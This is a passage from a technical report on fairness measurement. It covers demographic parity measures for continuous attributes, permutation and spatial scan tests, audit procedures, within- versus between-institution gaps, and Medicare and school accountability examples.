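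A measure of full independence has to compare whole distributions. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, use an *integral probability metric*, which is the largest difference that any test function v in a chosen set V can find. They average it over the attribute:

EIPM = E[ max over v in V of |E[v(Z) | x] − E[v(Z)]| ]

If Z is the wait and V includes a function that is 1 for waits over 30 days and 0 otherwise, this measure detects the 5-and-35-day schedule, even though the schedule satisfies mean parity. Kong and colleagues let Z be a recoded version of a model's input data. They prove that the GDP of any model built on Z is at most EIPM + 2κ, where κ measures how poorly the functions in V approximate the model. An agency could therefore recode its data once and let several teams build models on the result. However, they define the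 measure for a single-number attribute, such as P's share, not for a list of shares.

*Null-space projection* removes information about the attribute from the data. Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, find the combination of input variables that best predicts the attribute. They then project the data so that this combination is zero for every case, and repeat to remove what remains. Their version also handles curved relationships. In a test on income data with age as the attribute, removing only straight-line relationships eventually stopped improving fairness while the error kept rising, but their version continued to improve fairness. The method isn't designed for any particular fairness measure, so the analyst still has to choose one and decide when to stop.

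### DPVar and the four restaurants

Petrulionyte and colleagues use *DPVar*, the variance of the mean outcome across compositions:

DPVar = Var(E[T | x])

DPVar is zero exactly when mean parity holds. Dividing it by the total variance of T gives the share of the variation in waits that composition explains. In 2018 Junpei Komiyama and colleagues limited a linear version of that share when training models. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends the idea to attributes that nobody has recorded directly. If the analyst first divides the attribute into groups, DPVar becomes the quantity V that Shilova and colleagues maximise when they search for cut-offs.

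DPVar squares each deviation, so it gives more weight to large ones than GDP does. With two groups it also limits the composition-weighted gap:

gap² ≤ DPVar × Var(x) / (m(1 − m))²

Here m is P's share of all diners, and every average is over diners. The limit is looser when one group is small. For example, if no restaurant serves both groups, a DPVar of 1 squared day means a gap of 2 days when the groups are the same size, but 4.6 days when one group makes up 5% of diners.

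For the four restaurants in the original example, which wait 20, 10, 30 and 10 days, both measures depend heavily on how the analyst estimates E[T | x]:

| Estimate of E[T given x] | GDP (days) | DPVar (squared days) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the four waits | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Average of restaurants within 20 points of x | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Each restaurant's own wait | 7.5 | 68.8 |

The straight line predicts waits of 19.9, 18.1, 16.9 and 15.2 days, all within 2.4 days of the mean of 17.5. It misses the jump from 10 days at B to 30 at C. The estimate in the last row reproduces the jump exactly, but treats every difference between restaurants as an effect of composition. A department that publishes a GDP or DPVar should therefore say how it estimated E[T | x], and choose the method before looking at the waits.

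### Training a model for mean parity

Petrulionyte and colleagues train a model f to predict an outcome Y from data X while keeping its average prediction similar across values of a protected attribute A. They minimise

E[(f(X) − Y)²] + α × Var(E[f(X) | A])

The first term is the prediction error and the second is DPVar. A larger α gives parity more weight. The difficulty is that E[f(X) | A] is unknown and changes whenever the model changes.

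Their solution is to train on two levels, using separate halves of the training data.

1. On the inner level, a second model h learns to predict f's current predictions from A alone. The best such h is the average prediction at each value of A.
2. On the outer level, f changes slightly to reduce its error and the variance of h.
3. The two steps repeat, with h catching up before each change to f.

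The outer step has to allow for the fact that changing f also changes h. Petrulionyte and colleagues derive a simple formula for the direction of the change, called the gradient:

2E[(f(X) − Y) ∂f(X)] + 2αE[(h(A) − μ) ∂f(X)]

Here ∂f(X) is how a prediction changes with the model's parameters, and μ is the average of h. The first part of the formula moves each prediction towards the true outcome. The second lowers predictions for profiles whose average is above μ and raises them for profiles below it, in proportion to their distance from μ. The main algorithm, FBO, uses this formula. An alternative, ITD, trains h for several more steps and calculates how the result would change with f, which needs more time and memory.

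A synthetic test shows why the distinction between mean parity and independence matters. The first input's average changed with A. For the second input, only the spread changed. Raising α from 0 to 1 cuts the best linear model's weight on the first input from 0.98 to 0.49 and leaves its weight on the second unchanged. FBO stayed close to this ideal trade-off over almost the whole range. Penalties based on linear dependence failed, but the test was designed so that they could not detect the first input's relationship with A.

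They also ran the methods on 21 public datasets, treating some numerical variables as if they were protected. ITD most often had the lowest error among methods that met a given limit on DPVar. FBO came second under the strictest and loosest limits, but a modified version of Jiang and colleagues' method narrowly beat FBO under the middle one.

### Communities treated as people

For a test with real demographic data, Petrulionyte and colleagues used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities that Kearns and colleagues also used to predict violent crime. The data come from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and the FBI's 1995 crime figures, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009). Researchers at La Salle and Rutgers universities built the dataset to develop software for police departments, according to *Algorithmic Fairness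 Datasets* (2022), which lists more than two dozen fairness papers that use it. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) raises the concern that police might send units where a model predicts crime, and that the model might work much better for violent communities that are mostly White than for those that are mostly non-White.

Each row describes thousands of people, but researchers have often given it a single race, as if it were one person. They also disagree on how:

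- *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that researchers typically label a community Black if its value for the Black share exceeds 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives 1,038 Black communities and 956 others.
- *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019) sets the cut-off at 0.5.
- *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) splits each of four racial shares at its median, which gives eight overlapping groups.

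The survey then describes 115 of the 122 high-crime communities as "dominated by blacks", although a community can pass the 0.06 cut-off with only a small Black minority. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) makes 12 protected attributes from the racial statistics and analyses them alongside the age, sex and race of individuals in other datasets. A result for communities describes sets of towns rather than their residents, as with the subgroups of Kearns and colleagues.

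Mary and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Störck and colleagues keep the Black share as a number. Störck and colleagues also tested protecting the Black and White shares together. This gave slightly better trade-offs for the White share than protecting the Black share alone, and similar ones for the Black share. They point out that social scientists commonly treat race as a population percentage in such data, while machine-learning researchers often turn it into categories for convenience.

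### Ten attributes at once

Petrulionyte and colleagues used ten numbers for each community as the protected attribute: four shares by race or ethnicity, four by age, the share born abroad and the share with limited English. They removed these and closely related variables from the model's input, which left 72 predictors. Each of five random splits put 600 communities in each half of the training data, 397 in a set for choosing settings and 397 in a final test set.

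Jiang and colleagues' smoothing method could not run on all ten attributes because its published code evaluates the average prediction at 18 values of each attribute. Two attributes need 18² = 324 points, and ten need 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. Storing the coordinates for one batch of 200 communities would take about 28.6 petabytes. Petrulionyte and colleagues compressed the ten attributes into two before applying the method, which kept only 64% of the attributes' variation. They judged every method on all ten, so the smoothing method was at a disadvantage.

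FBO and ITD gave some of the best trade-offs between accuracy and DPVar, but so did a much simpler method that Adrián Pérez-Suay and colleagues published in 2017, which penalises linear dependence between the predictions and the attributes. This method took 0.6 seconds to fit all its candidate models, compared with 9.4 for FBO, 47 for ITD and 111 for the compressed smoothing method. The two-level approach therefore has no clear advantage on this dataset, though it could have one where average outcomes rise and then fall with composition.

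When DPVar counted twice as much as squared error, FBO had lower average error and DPVar than the compressed smoothing method, and a better combined score in all five splits. When DPVar counted ten times as much, FBO's advantage was small enough to be due to chance, and ITD did worse than the smoothing method in every split. When DPVar had no weight, the smoothing method was slightly more accurate than FBO and ITD. Petrulionyte and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, because the five splits reuse the same communities.

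They also caution that DPVar does not control for differences in spread or extremes, that averages are hard to estimate when there are many attributes, and that results about communities and reported crime are not findings about individuals. Their DPVar counts each community once, regardless of population, so even a value of zero would not guarantee equal average predictions for Black and White residents. Equal predictions would not necessarily be fair either. If police follow the model, lowering the prediction for a dangerous town could leave its residents with less protection.

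### Finding out which group loses

If the four restaurants' waits are reversed, so that A, B, C and D wait 10, 30, 10 and 20 days, the straight-line GDP and DPVar are still 1.5 days and 2.9 squared days. But Q's diners now wait two days longer than P's, instead of two days less. Maximal correlation and the integral probability metric also don't show which group waits longer. An analyst should therefore publish each group's composition-weighted average next to any of these measures, along with the compositions that have the longest and shortest estimated waits.

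Regression coefficients seem to offer a more direct answer, but shares that sum to one make them easy to misread. Suppose that average waits follow

T = 10 × White share + 20 × Black share + 30 × Hispanic share

A standard regression with a constant term has to leave out one share, because the other two determine it. Leaving out the White share gives T = 10 + 10 × Black share + 20 × Hispanic share. Leaving out the Hispanic share gives T = 30 − 20 × White share − 10 × Black share. Both equations predict 17 days for the 50/30/20 restaurant, but the coefficient on the Black share is +10 in the first and −10 in the second. This coefficient measures how T changes when Black diners replace members of the omitted group, because one share can't rise while all the others stay fixed.

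The constraint that shares sum to one affects other methods too. Störck and colleagues warn that their method for several attributes can fail if the attributes are linearly dependent. Shares that sum to one become linearly dependent once an analyst subtracts their averages. Dropping one share solves this, but it can change which restaurants a smoothing method treats as similar. Restaurants at 50/30/20 and 40/40/20 are 0.14 apart if the analyst drops the last share and 0.10 apart if the first is dropped. Keeping all the shares when measuring distance avoids this arbitrary choice. The crime data has a different problem, because some of the age bands among its ten attributes overlap.

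### Rare compositions

A city may have hundreds of restaurants but only a few with a particular demographic mix. Kong and colleagues note that with a continuous attribute there is at most one observation at each exact value, so every estimate of E[T | x] uses data from restaurants with other compositions. Where there are few similar restaurants, a smoothing method must either use data from very different ones or rely on two or three waits.

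Rare compositions also have little effect on the final figure. Suppose that 3 of 300 equally busy restaurants serve almost only P and wait 30 days longer than all the others. GDP is about 0.6 days, which looks negligible. DPVar is about 8.9 squared days, and its square root, about 3 days, is more noticeable but still only a tenth of the delay. The department could report the three restaurants separately, but with so few, a single date that was late by chance could account for much of the difference.

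Random differences also push the overall measures, GDP and DPVar, above zero, because neither can be negative. If the department assigned the waits of 20, 10, 30 and 10 days to the four restaurants at random, the straight-line DPVar would average about 23 squared days, roughly eight times the 2.9 in the example.

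## Testing whether a gap between places is more than chance

In the invented city with four restaurants, P's diners wait two days longer than Q's on average. The department needs no test to establish that gap for these diners. But it also wants to know whether its way of setting dates works against P, because if it does, the gap is likely to return with the next schedule. A schedule that took no account of who eats where could also produce a two-day gap by chance.

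### Reassigning the four waits

An analyst can check this with a *permutation test*, which keeps the same waits and restaurants but changes which restaurant gets which wait. If dates had nothing to do with composition, every arrangement was equally likely. The waits are 10, 10, 20 and 30 days, and because two are the same, there are 12 distinct arrangements. The gap between P and Q in each is

gap = 0.4 × (A's wait − D's wait) + 0.1 × (B's wait − C's wait)

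The figure is 0.4 because A serves 800 more diners from P than from Q, out of 2,000 in each group. The 12 gaps are 9, 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, −1, −2, −4, −6, −7 and −9 days.

Five of the 12 put P at a disadvantage of at least two days, so the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance, is 5/12, or 42%. Analysts usually want a p-value below 5% before they treat a gap as evidence, so the two-day gap is no evidence of unfairness. An analyst who had no prior reason to worry about P in particular should count gaps in both directions, which raises the p-value to 10/12, or 83%.

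It isn't evidence of fairness either. Even the worst possible arrangement for P, a gap of nine days, has a p-value of 1/12, or 8%, so a department could deliberately give P's diners the longest waits and still pass the test.

With hundreds of restaurants there are too many arrangements to list, so the analyst draws perhaps 999 at random. To get the p-value, the analyst counts the random arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one, adds one for the real schedule, and divides by 1,000. The same shuffling gives a benchmark for GDP and DPVar.

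### How many restaurants a test needs

The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a gap that really is systematic. For equally busy restaurants and two groups of equal size, the gaps from random shuffling have a standard deviation of

2 × √S × s / √(N − 1)

where S is the segregation index, s is the standard deviation of the waits and N is the number of restaurants. For the four restaurants, S is 0.34 and s is 8.3 days, which gives 5.6 days. The next table keeps those values of S and s and changes only N. It uses a normal approximation and counts only gaps against P.

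| Restaurants | Smallest gap with a p-value below 5% | Chance of detecting a systematic two-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 days | 23% |
| 40 | 2.5 days | 36% |
| 150 | 1.3 days | 81% |
| 300 | 0.9 days | 97% |

With 40 restaurants, an analyst would miss a systematic two-day gap about two times in three. A department that publishes a test should also publish the smallest gap the test could reliably detect, since "no significant difference" means little without it.

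### When one office decides for a whole area

The table assumes that the department sets each date separately. Saxena and colleagues point out that many standard tests assume independent observations, but nearby places tend to resemble each other. Restaurants on one street may have buildings of a similar age, similar diners and the same inspector.

Suppose a city has 40 restaurants in four areas of ten, and the areas have the same compositions as A, B, C and D. One inspector covers each area, and every restaurant waits 30 days in the first area, 20 in the second and 10 in the other two. P's diners wait nine days longer than Q's. To test this gap, an analyst should shuffle whatever unit the decisions were made for, which here is the area. Shuffling the four inspectors among the areas produces a nine-day gap once in 12 times, and the slowest inspector may have been given the area with the most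 P diners by chance. Shuffling the 40 waits one by one would almost never produce such a gap, which would make the evidence of unfairness look overwhelming even though only four inspectors made these decisions.

Many cases fall between these extremes, because an inspector influences the dates in an area without fixing them all. If waits within an area have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 restaurants provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 11, independent ones. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* proposes testing for this dependence first, then filtering it out before looking for bias.

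Shuffling can also allow for legitimate differences. If the department is right to visit restaurants with poor hygiene records sooner, the analyst can limit the swaps to restaurants with similar records. Suppose A and B have good records, and C and D have poor ones. Four arrangements remain, with gaps of 2, −1, −4 and −7 days. The real gap is now the largest possible, but its p-value is still 25%. Stricter matching makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer arrangements to compare with the real one.

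### Searching the map for unusual regions

A citywide average can hide one badly treated neighbourhood. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, adapt the *spatial scan test*, a method for finding clusters of disease, to look for such places. It works on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a restaurant waits more than 30 days:

1. Choose a large set of candidate regions, such as squares of many sizes.
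2. For each region, calculate how much better the data fit two separate rates, one inside and one outside, than a single rate for the whole map.
3. Keep the region with the highest score.
4. Simulate many maps with the same locations, giving every case the same chance of a yes, and repeat the whole search on each.
5. Rank the real map's highest score among the simulated ones. If it comes 5th out of 1,000, the p-value is 0.5%.

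The score in step 2 is

ℓ(inside) + ℓ(outside) − ℓ(everywhere)

where, for k yeses among n cases, ℓ = k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n). It rewards large regions as well as large differences. In a city where 500 of 1,000 restaurants wait too long, a region where 8 out of 10 do scores 1.9, while one where 80 out of 100 do scores 21.

Because every simulated map goes through the same search, the p-value allows for the number of regions examined.

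Sacharidis and colleagues applied the test to 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America in 2021, of which 62% were approvals. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells differed significantly from the rest. The highest-scoring cell, in northern California, had almost 8,000 applications and an 84% approval rate. For comparison, they ranked cells by their contribution to the measure of Xie and colleagues, which averages the variance between regions over many grids. The top cells in that ranking had very few applications, including one in Iowa with five, all denied. At the overall denial rate of 38%, five applications have a 0.8% chance of all being denied, so this could easily happen by chance somewhere on a map with thousands of cells.

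The test picks out differences in either direction, and the California cell was a favoured one. It takes no account of who lives in a region or how creditworthy the applicants are. Saxena and colleagues object that treating places differently is not in itself unlawful, so a test that uses location alone can't establish discrimination against a protected group. The simulated maps also treat every decision as independent. If one slow inspector covers an area, the test will probably flag it. Waits there are in fact longer, but the result doesn't show that the area's diners are the reason.

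In 2025 Saxena, Ronit Mathur and Cyrus Shahabi published a variant, the *Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework*, that allows for legitimate differences. As Lettich and colleagues describe it, the method finds pairs of areas that are alike in legitimate characteristics but differ in the protected one, then uses a modified scan test to compare outcomes within each pair. A health department could compare two districts with similar hygiene records whose diners come from different groups. Someone has to define "similar", which may take detailed knowledge of the field. Lettich and colleagues also warn that merging a badly treated area with a well-treated neighbour can still hide the bad treatment, and that neither scan paper measured how often its method detects real unfairness.

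### The B-Fair measure

B-Fair, the measure that Jafta and colleagues developed for decisions about individuals, also compares like with like, but uses pairs of people. It links people with similar qualifications after removing the part of each qualification that their location explains. The score is

Σ w × |difference in local share| × Δ / Σ w

The weight w is larger for more similar pairs, and the local share is the estimated share of the protected group where each person lives. Δ is 1 if only the person from the place with the higher share gets the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. For example, if two similar loan applicants live where the shares are 60% and 20%, and the bank refuses only the first, the pair contributes 0.4 times its weight.

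Even a fair system scores above zero by chance. If the bank refused each of these two applicants independently with a probability of 50%, it would have a 25% chance of refusing only the first, so the pair would add 0.1 times its weight to the score on average. In a less segregated city, where the two shares were 45% and 35%, the pair would add only 0.025 times its weight, so a score that is normal in one city can be alarming in another.

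Jafta and colleagues applied the measure to car insurance in Chicago, using average premiums for a standard safe driver by insurer and ZIP code. The score was just below the threshold from a permutation test (p = 0.068). The team then recalculated the score 500 times to allow for uncertainty in the demographic map and in the comparison of risks. All 500 exceeded the threshold, and the team called the result decisive.

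That goes too far, because the recalculations kept the premiums fixed and so don't account for the possibility that high premiums and minority neighbourhoods coincide by chance. Both are strongly clustered in Chicago, which makes such a coincidence more likely. The estimated premium gap of 11–12% agrees with an earlier investigation by ProPublica and Consumer Reports, which found that 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged at least 10% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in mostly White ones with similar risk.

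### Six steps for an audit

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit procedure built around B-Fair that deals with clustering directly. The regulator carries out the first two steps before anyone examines the outcomes, and the auditor carries out the remaining steps.

1. Declare who is comparable, by listing the features that may legitimately affect the decision and saying how to treat location. Location reflects a real risk in flood insurance, but a low-income address should not lower a credit score.
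2. Declare the *fair world*, meaning how much outcomes may vary across the map in a fair system, and over what distances.
3. Estimate the demographic map and the effect of location on people's features, without using the outcomes.
4. Calculate the disparity as a range of likely values, and base the decision on the low end of that range.
5. Fit the declared fair world to the audited population, simulate new outcomes from it many times, and flag the system if no more than 5% of the simulated scores are as high as the real one.
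6. Report the verdict with the declarations, the fair-world benchmark, the p-value and the limits of the conclusion.

The second declaration is the hardest. The fair world has to allow some variation across the map, or every regional difference will look like discrimination. But if it allows any pattern, it also allows discrimination, because the places where a minority lives form a pattern too. A health department would have to decide, for example, whether outlying districts may wait longer because inspectors need more time to reach them. More data can't settle such a question, and a regulator who answers it after seeing the outcomes can pick the answer that leads to the verdict they want.

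In the simulations, the declaration was a smooth surface built on a grid of points. When the demographic map and people's merit were known exactly, the audit flagged 4.4% of fair systems and 46.6% of unfair ones with a three-by-three grid. With a five-by-five grid, it flagged 3.2% of fair systems and 14.6% of unfair ones, because the more flexible surface absorbed much of the unfairness.

### How often the audit is wrong

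Nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated cities of 800 people each. Bad outcomes clustered in some areas for legitimate reasons unrelated to the protected group. In the unfair cities, living where the group's share was higher also raised the odds of a bad outcome, making them about 1.6 times as high at a share of 60% as at 20%.

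| Benchmark for a fair system | Demographic map and merit | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit alone, no legitimate clustering | Known | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Threshold borrowed from other cities | Known | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Calibrated on the audited city | Known | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Threshold borrowed from other cities | Estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Calibrated on the audited city | Estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

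The target false-alarm rate for fair systems was 5%. Ignoring legitimate clustering caused about three times as many false alarms, because the simulated outcomes were too evenly spread and made an ordinary coincidence look extreme. Shuffling 40 restaurants is misleading for the same reason when four inspectors set the dates.

The borrowed threshold came from fair cities without clustering. Clustering hardly changed the average score of a fair city, but it made scores vary much more from one city to the next. Auditing more people reduced the resulting errors but didn't solve the problem. With the map and merit known, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities when 400 people were audited and 17.8% when 1,600 were.

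A fair simulated city scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but below its own threshold of 0.0508. An unfair one scored 0.0405, below the borrowed threshold but above its own threshold of 0.0396. Jafta and colleagues picked these two cities to illustrate the effect, and calibration does not usually correct errors in both directions. In the last two rows of the table, it reduced false alarms by almost two-thirds but lowered detection from 27.4% to 22.4%.

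The last row is the most realistic because a real auditor has to estimate the demographic map. In that row, the audit misses more than three-quarters of unfair systems. If half of all systems were unfair to this degree, about 45% of those that passed would still be unfair, so passing would be only weak evidence of fairness. Being flagged would be more informative, since about 87% of flagged systems would be unfair, compared with 75% under the borrowed threshold.

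These rates apply to decisions about individual people, with 800 people in each city. They can't be used for a city with 40 restaurants, where power could be even lower. The model of a fair world would also need to change, because its smooth surface can't reproduce a sudden jump in waits at the border between two inspectors' areas. A health department can still work in the same order, stating which restaurants are comparable and which local differences are acceptable before it looks at the waits.

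## Rating one organisation on how it treats many groups

Inspection dates differ only between restaurants, but hospitals and schools can also treat their own groups differently, and a regulator can rate each of them on that. But good ratings all round don't guarantee equal results. Suppose North Hospital and South Hospital each receive 1,000 requests for a specialist treatment:

| Hospital | Requests from P | Requests from Q | Approval rate for P | Approval rate for Q |
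|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| South | 100 | 900 | 80% | 80% |

Neither hospital has a within-entity gap, but P's patients get 450 approvals at North and 80 at South, or 53% overall, while Q's patients get 50 at North and 720 at South, or 77% overall. The between-entity gap is 24 points. A regulator who rated each hospital separately would pass both. North's approval rate may be lower because it has fewer specialists or because its patients need the treatment less often. Whoever funds both hospitals is better placed than either hospital to find out why.

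Many real cases contain both kinds of gap, and an analyst can separate them. For each entity, let p be the share of all P's patients who go there, q the share of all Q's patients who go there, and a and b the average outcomes there for P and Q. Then

P's average − Q's average = Σ ½(p + q)(a − b) + Σ (p − q) × ½(a + b)

The first sum is the within-entity part and the second is the between-entity part. For North and South they are 0 and −24 points. In an earlier example, P's patients waited 30 minutes and Q's waited 80 at one hospital, while everyone waited 20 at another. P's patients waited 4 minutes less overall, which is the sum of −25 minutes within hospitals and +21 between them. These two large gaps nearly cancel, so they can't be seen from the total. The split also depends on the weights. Weighting each hospital's gap by the share of P's patients who go there, instead of by the average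 of p and q, gives −40 and +36, so an analyst should state which weights a report uses.

### Inequality indices that split into parts

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use a family of measures that economists developed for incomes, the *generalised entropy indices*. In the version they use for their experiments, if b is each person's benefit, μ is the average benefit and n is the number of people,

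E = (1/2n) Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

This is half the variance divided by the square of the average, and it is zero when everyone gets the same. For any division of people into groups that don't overlap, it splits exactly:

E = Σ (n₉/n)(μ₉/μ)² E₉ + ½ Σ (n₉/n)[(μ₉/μ)² − 1]

where n₉, μ₉ and E₉ are the size, average benefit and index of group g. The first sum is inequality among members of the same group. The second is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average.

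If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the index for the 2,000 patients is 0.269. When the patients are grouped by hospital, the between-group part of the index is 0.027. Splitting each hospital's patients into P and Q leaves that part at 0.027. A within-entity gap at either hospital would have raised it, so neither hospital has one.

The other 0.242 arises because each hospital approves some patients and refuses others, which is appropriate if the patients' needs differ. Speicher and colleagues allow for this with a different benefit score that gives 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved approval and 0 for a wrongful refusal. In their example of ten people in three groups, one model's index is 0.2, and only 0.025 of that comes from differences between the groups. The score requires knowing who deserved approval, which a hospital may never learn about the patients it refused.

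Reducing only the between-group part of the index can increase overall unfairness. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients from P and Q, and gives P's patients 18 minutes each with a doctor and Q's patients 22. The index is 0.005, all of it between the groups. If the clinic instead gives half of P's patients 5 minutes and the other half 35, and all of Q's patients 20, the between-group part falls to zero but the index rises to 0.14. Speicher and colleagues found that existing methods for making models fairer sometimes raised overall unfairness in this way.

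They see the index's weighting by group size as an advantage, but it makes a small group's disadvantage look minor, as generalised demographic parity also does. If a hospital approves 30% of requests from group P and 80% from group Q, the between-group part of the index is 0.103 when the groups are equal in size but only 0.010 when P makes up 5% of patients.

### Models that several institutions train together

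Hospitals or banks that can't share their records can still train a model together. In *federated learning*, each institution trains on its own data and sends the resulting model to a central server, which combines the models. Researchers call a gap between groups within one institution a *local* disparity, and a gap between groups across all the institutions' data a *global* disparity.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measure both in bits of information. Global disparity is how much a decision reveals about a person's group. Local disparity is how much it reveals to someone who already knows which institution made the decision. They show that

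global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

*Unique* disparity appears both within individual institutions and across all of them, as when every bank approves men and rejects women. *Redundant* disparity arises when the groups use different institutions. For example, suppose a bank with 90% female customers rejects everyone and a bank with 90% male customers approves everyone. Each bank treats men and women alike, but the global disparity is 0.53 bits. *Masked* disparity arises when opposite biases cancel out. If one bank approves only men, another approves only women, and both have the same mix of customers, overall approval rates are equal although each bank discriminates completely.

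Removing local disparity therefore removes global disparity only if the redundant part is zero. It is guaranteed to be zero when every institution has the same mix of groups, but software can't bring that about. The measure separates the causes well but, like maximal correlation, is hard to interpret. For example, the 24-point gap between P and Q at North and South amounts to 0.046 bits.

Institutions that want both kinds of fairness face a conflict. If each hospital treats P and Q alike, the global gap is 0.8 times the difference between South's approval rate and North's. To bring that gap below 5 points, the hospitals must keep their rates within about 6 points of each other, even if South's patients need the treatment more. Alternatively, North could raise its approval rate for P to 77% and leave Q's at 50%, which would close the global gap but create a local gap of 27 points.

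*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lets users set these limits, with one for the global gap and a separate one for each institution. It then looks for the most accurate set of models, one per institution, that meets all the limits. It can impose the limits during training or by adjusting a finished model, and it handles decisions with more than two outcomes. In the paper's experiments, it balanced accuracy with the two kinds of fairness better than earlier methods. Someone still has to choose the limits, and tight ones can greatly reduce accuracy when the institutions' patients differ.

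### Medicare's two comparisons

Medicare has given hospitals both kinds of comparison for readmissions within 30 days. Its *within-hospital method* subtracts the readmission rate of a hospital's other patients from that of its low-income patients, meaning those who also qualify for Medicaid. Its *across-hospital method* compares a hospital's low-income patients with low-income patients nationally. Both adjust the hospital's rates for age and illness. Suppose the national rate for low-income patients is 20%:

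| Hospital | Low-income patients readmitted | Other patients readmitted | Within-hospital result | Across-hospital result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 24% | 24% | No gap | Worse than the nation |
| South | 17% | 14% | Worse for low-income patients | Better than the nation |

A low-income patient would do better at South, although only North treats its patients alike. In *Measuring hospital‐specific disparities by dual eligibility and race to reduce health inequities* (2019), Lloren, Liu and colleagues, who developed the within-hospital measure, therefore recommend publishing it alongside overall quality and a comparison between hospitals.

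Their model for a patient at hospital j is

log-odds of readmission = illness + γ + (β + ε)(X − X̄) + β₂(X̄ − M)

Here X is 1 for a low-income patient and 0 for anyone else, X̄ is the low-income share at the hospital, and M is the average of that share across hospitals. γ is the hospital's general quality, β is the average gap inside hospitals, and ε is how far this hospital's gap departs from that average. The last term captures the effect of being at a hospital with many low-income patients, so that this effect isn't counted as a gap inside the hospital.

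Lloren and colleagues fitted the model to more than 3 million Medicare admissions from 2012–15. For heart failure, hospitals readmitted 25.2% of low-income patients and 21.2% of others, a gap of 4 points. After adjustment for illness, the income gap within the median hospital was 1.1 points for heart failure, 1.1 for heart attacks and 0.6 for pneumonia. The gap was statistically significant at no hospitals for heart attacks, one for heart failure and seven for pneumonia. The racial gap in pneumonia readmissions was larger, and 237 hospitals had a significant gap in favour of White patients.

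Medicare's categories do not depend on statistical significance. Quality Reporting Center's *30-Day Unplanned Readmissions for Cancer Patients (PCH-36) Disparity Methods* (2024) explains the version for 11 cancer hospitals, in which a gap of more than one percentage point in either direction counts as a disparity. This rule would label more than three-quarters of the hospitals in Lloren and colleagues' heart failure estimates as worse for low-income patients, although only one had a statistically significant gap. For pneumonia, it would label most hospitals as having similar outcomes. When a hospital has few patients, a model of this kind pulls its estimate towards the national average, so the label can depend more on the illness than on the hospital.

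The across-hospital benchmark has a different weakness, because it treats the national gap as normal. A hospital that readmits 25% of its low-income heart failure patients matches the national rate for such patients, but its rate is 3 percentage points higher than the national rate for all patients. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, used the all-patient benchmark instead in its reports for rehabilitation and other care after a hospital stay, which are described in its *Health Equity National Summary Report*. *Measuring health disparities using a continuous social risk factor* adapts both methods to use a neighbourhood's socioeconomic score, without dividing patients into "low" and "high". The adapted methods produced results for more hospitals, but the results covered a narrower range.

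These comparisons have mostly been for information, whereas Medicare's five bands change penalties. The first reports, on pneumonia in 2018, were confidential and didn't affect payment, according to SDAHO's *CMS to provide hospital-specific reports for preview* (2018). The 2024 cancer reports were also confidential and didn't affect payment. CMS (2025) announced in August that it would stop giving hospitals disparity results by race, ethnicity and type of insurance. The announcement doesn't mention the readmission reports on low-income patients. Medicare also removed a separate equity adjustment from its hospital bonus scheme, starting in the 2026 fiscal year (Wisconsin Hospital Association, *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2026 Final Rule*).

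### Turning several results into one rating

A regulator who wants a single rating needs an aggregation rule. Here are two invented schools, with the share of pupils in each group who pass a test:

| School | Group P | Group Q | Group R | Average | Worst group | Does every group reach 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 95% | 90% | 61% | 82% | 61% | No |
| Lake | 78% | 77% | 76% | 77% | 76% | Yes |

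Hill wins on the average because its results for P and Q make up for its results for R. If the average also weights each group by its number of pupils, a small group hardly affects it. Rating by the worst group prevents this, but then Hill gets no credit for improving anyone outside R. Deming et al. describe such a rule in Texas, where a high school's rating depended on its lowest pass rate for any combination of test and group, such as White pupils in maths. When all groups face the same standard, this amounts to requiring every group to meet it, because if the worst group meets it, the others do too.

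Both of these rules put schools with more groups at a disadvantage, even if they teach every group equally well. If every group must pass, and each passes independently with probability 0.9, a school with one group passes 90% of the time, a school with three passes 73% of the time and a school with five passes 59%. For the worst-group rule, suppose every group's true pass rate is 80% and chance moves each year's result by about 5 points. A school with one group will score 80% on average, but a school with five will average about 74%, because its rating is the lowest of five results. The average over groups doesn't have this bias.

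### Evidence from US schools

In 2000 California paid schools and their staff about $124 per pupil if test scores rose by a set amount for the school as a whole and for each large enough racial or economic group. In *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, Kane and Staiger (2002) compare this rule to making a school flip a coin for each group and rewarding it only if every coin lands heads. They estimate that 50% to 80% of the variation in annual score changes is temporary. Some of it comes from small numbers of pupils, and some from one-off events such as a flu outbreak or a dog barking outside on the day of the test.

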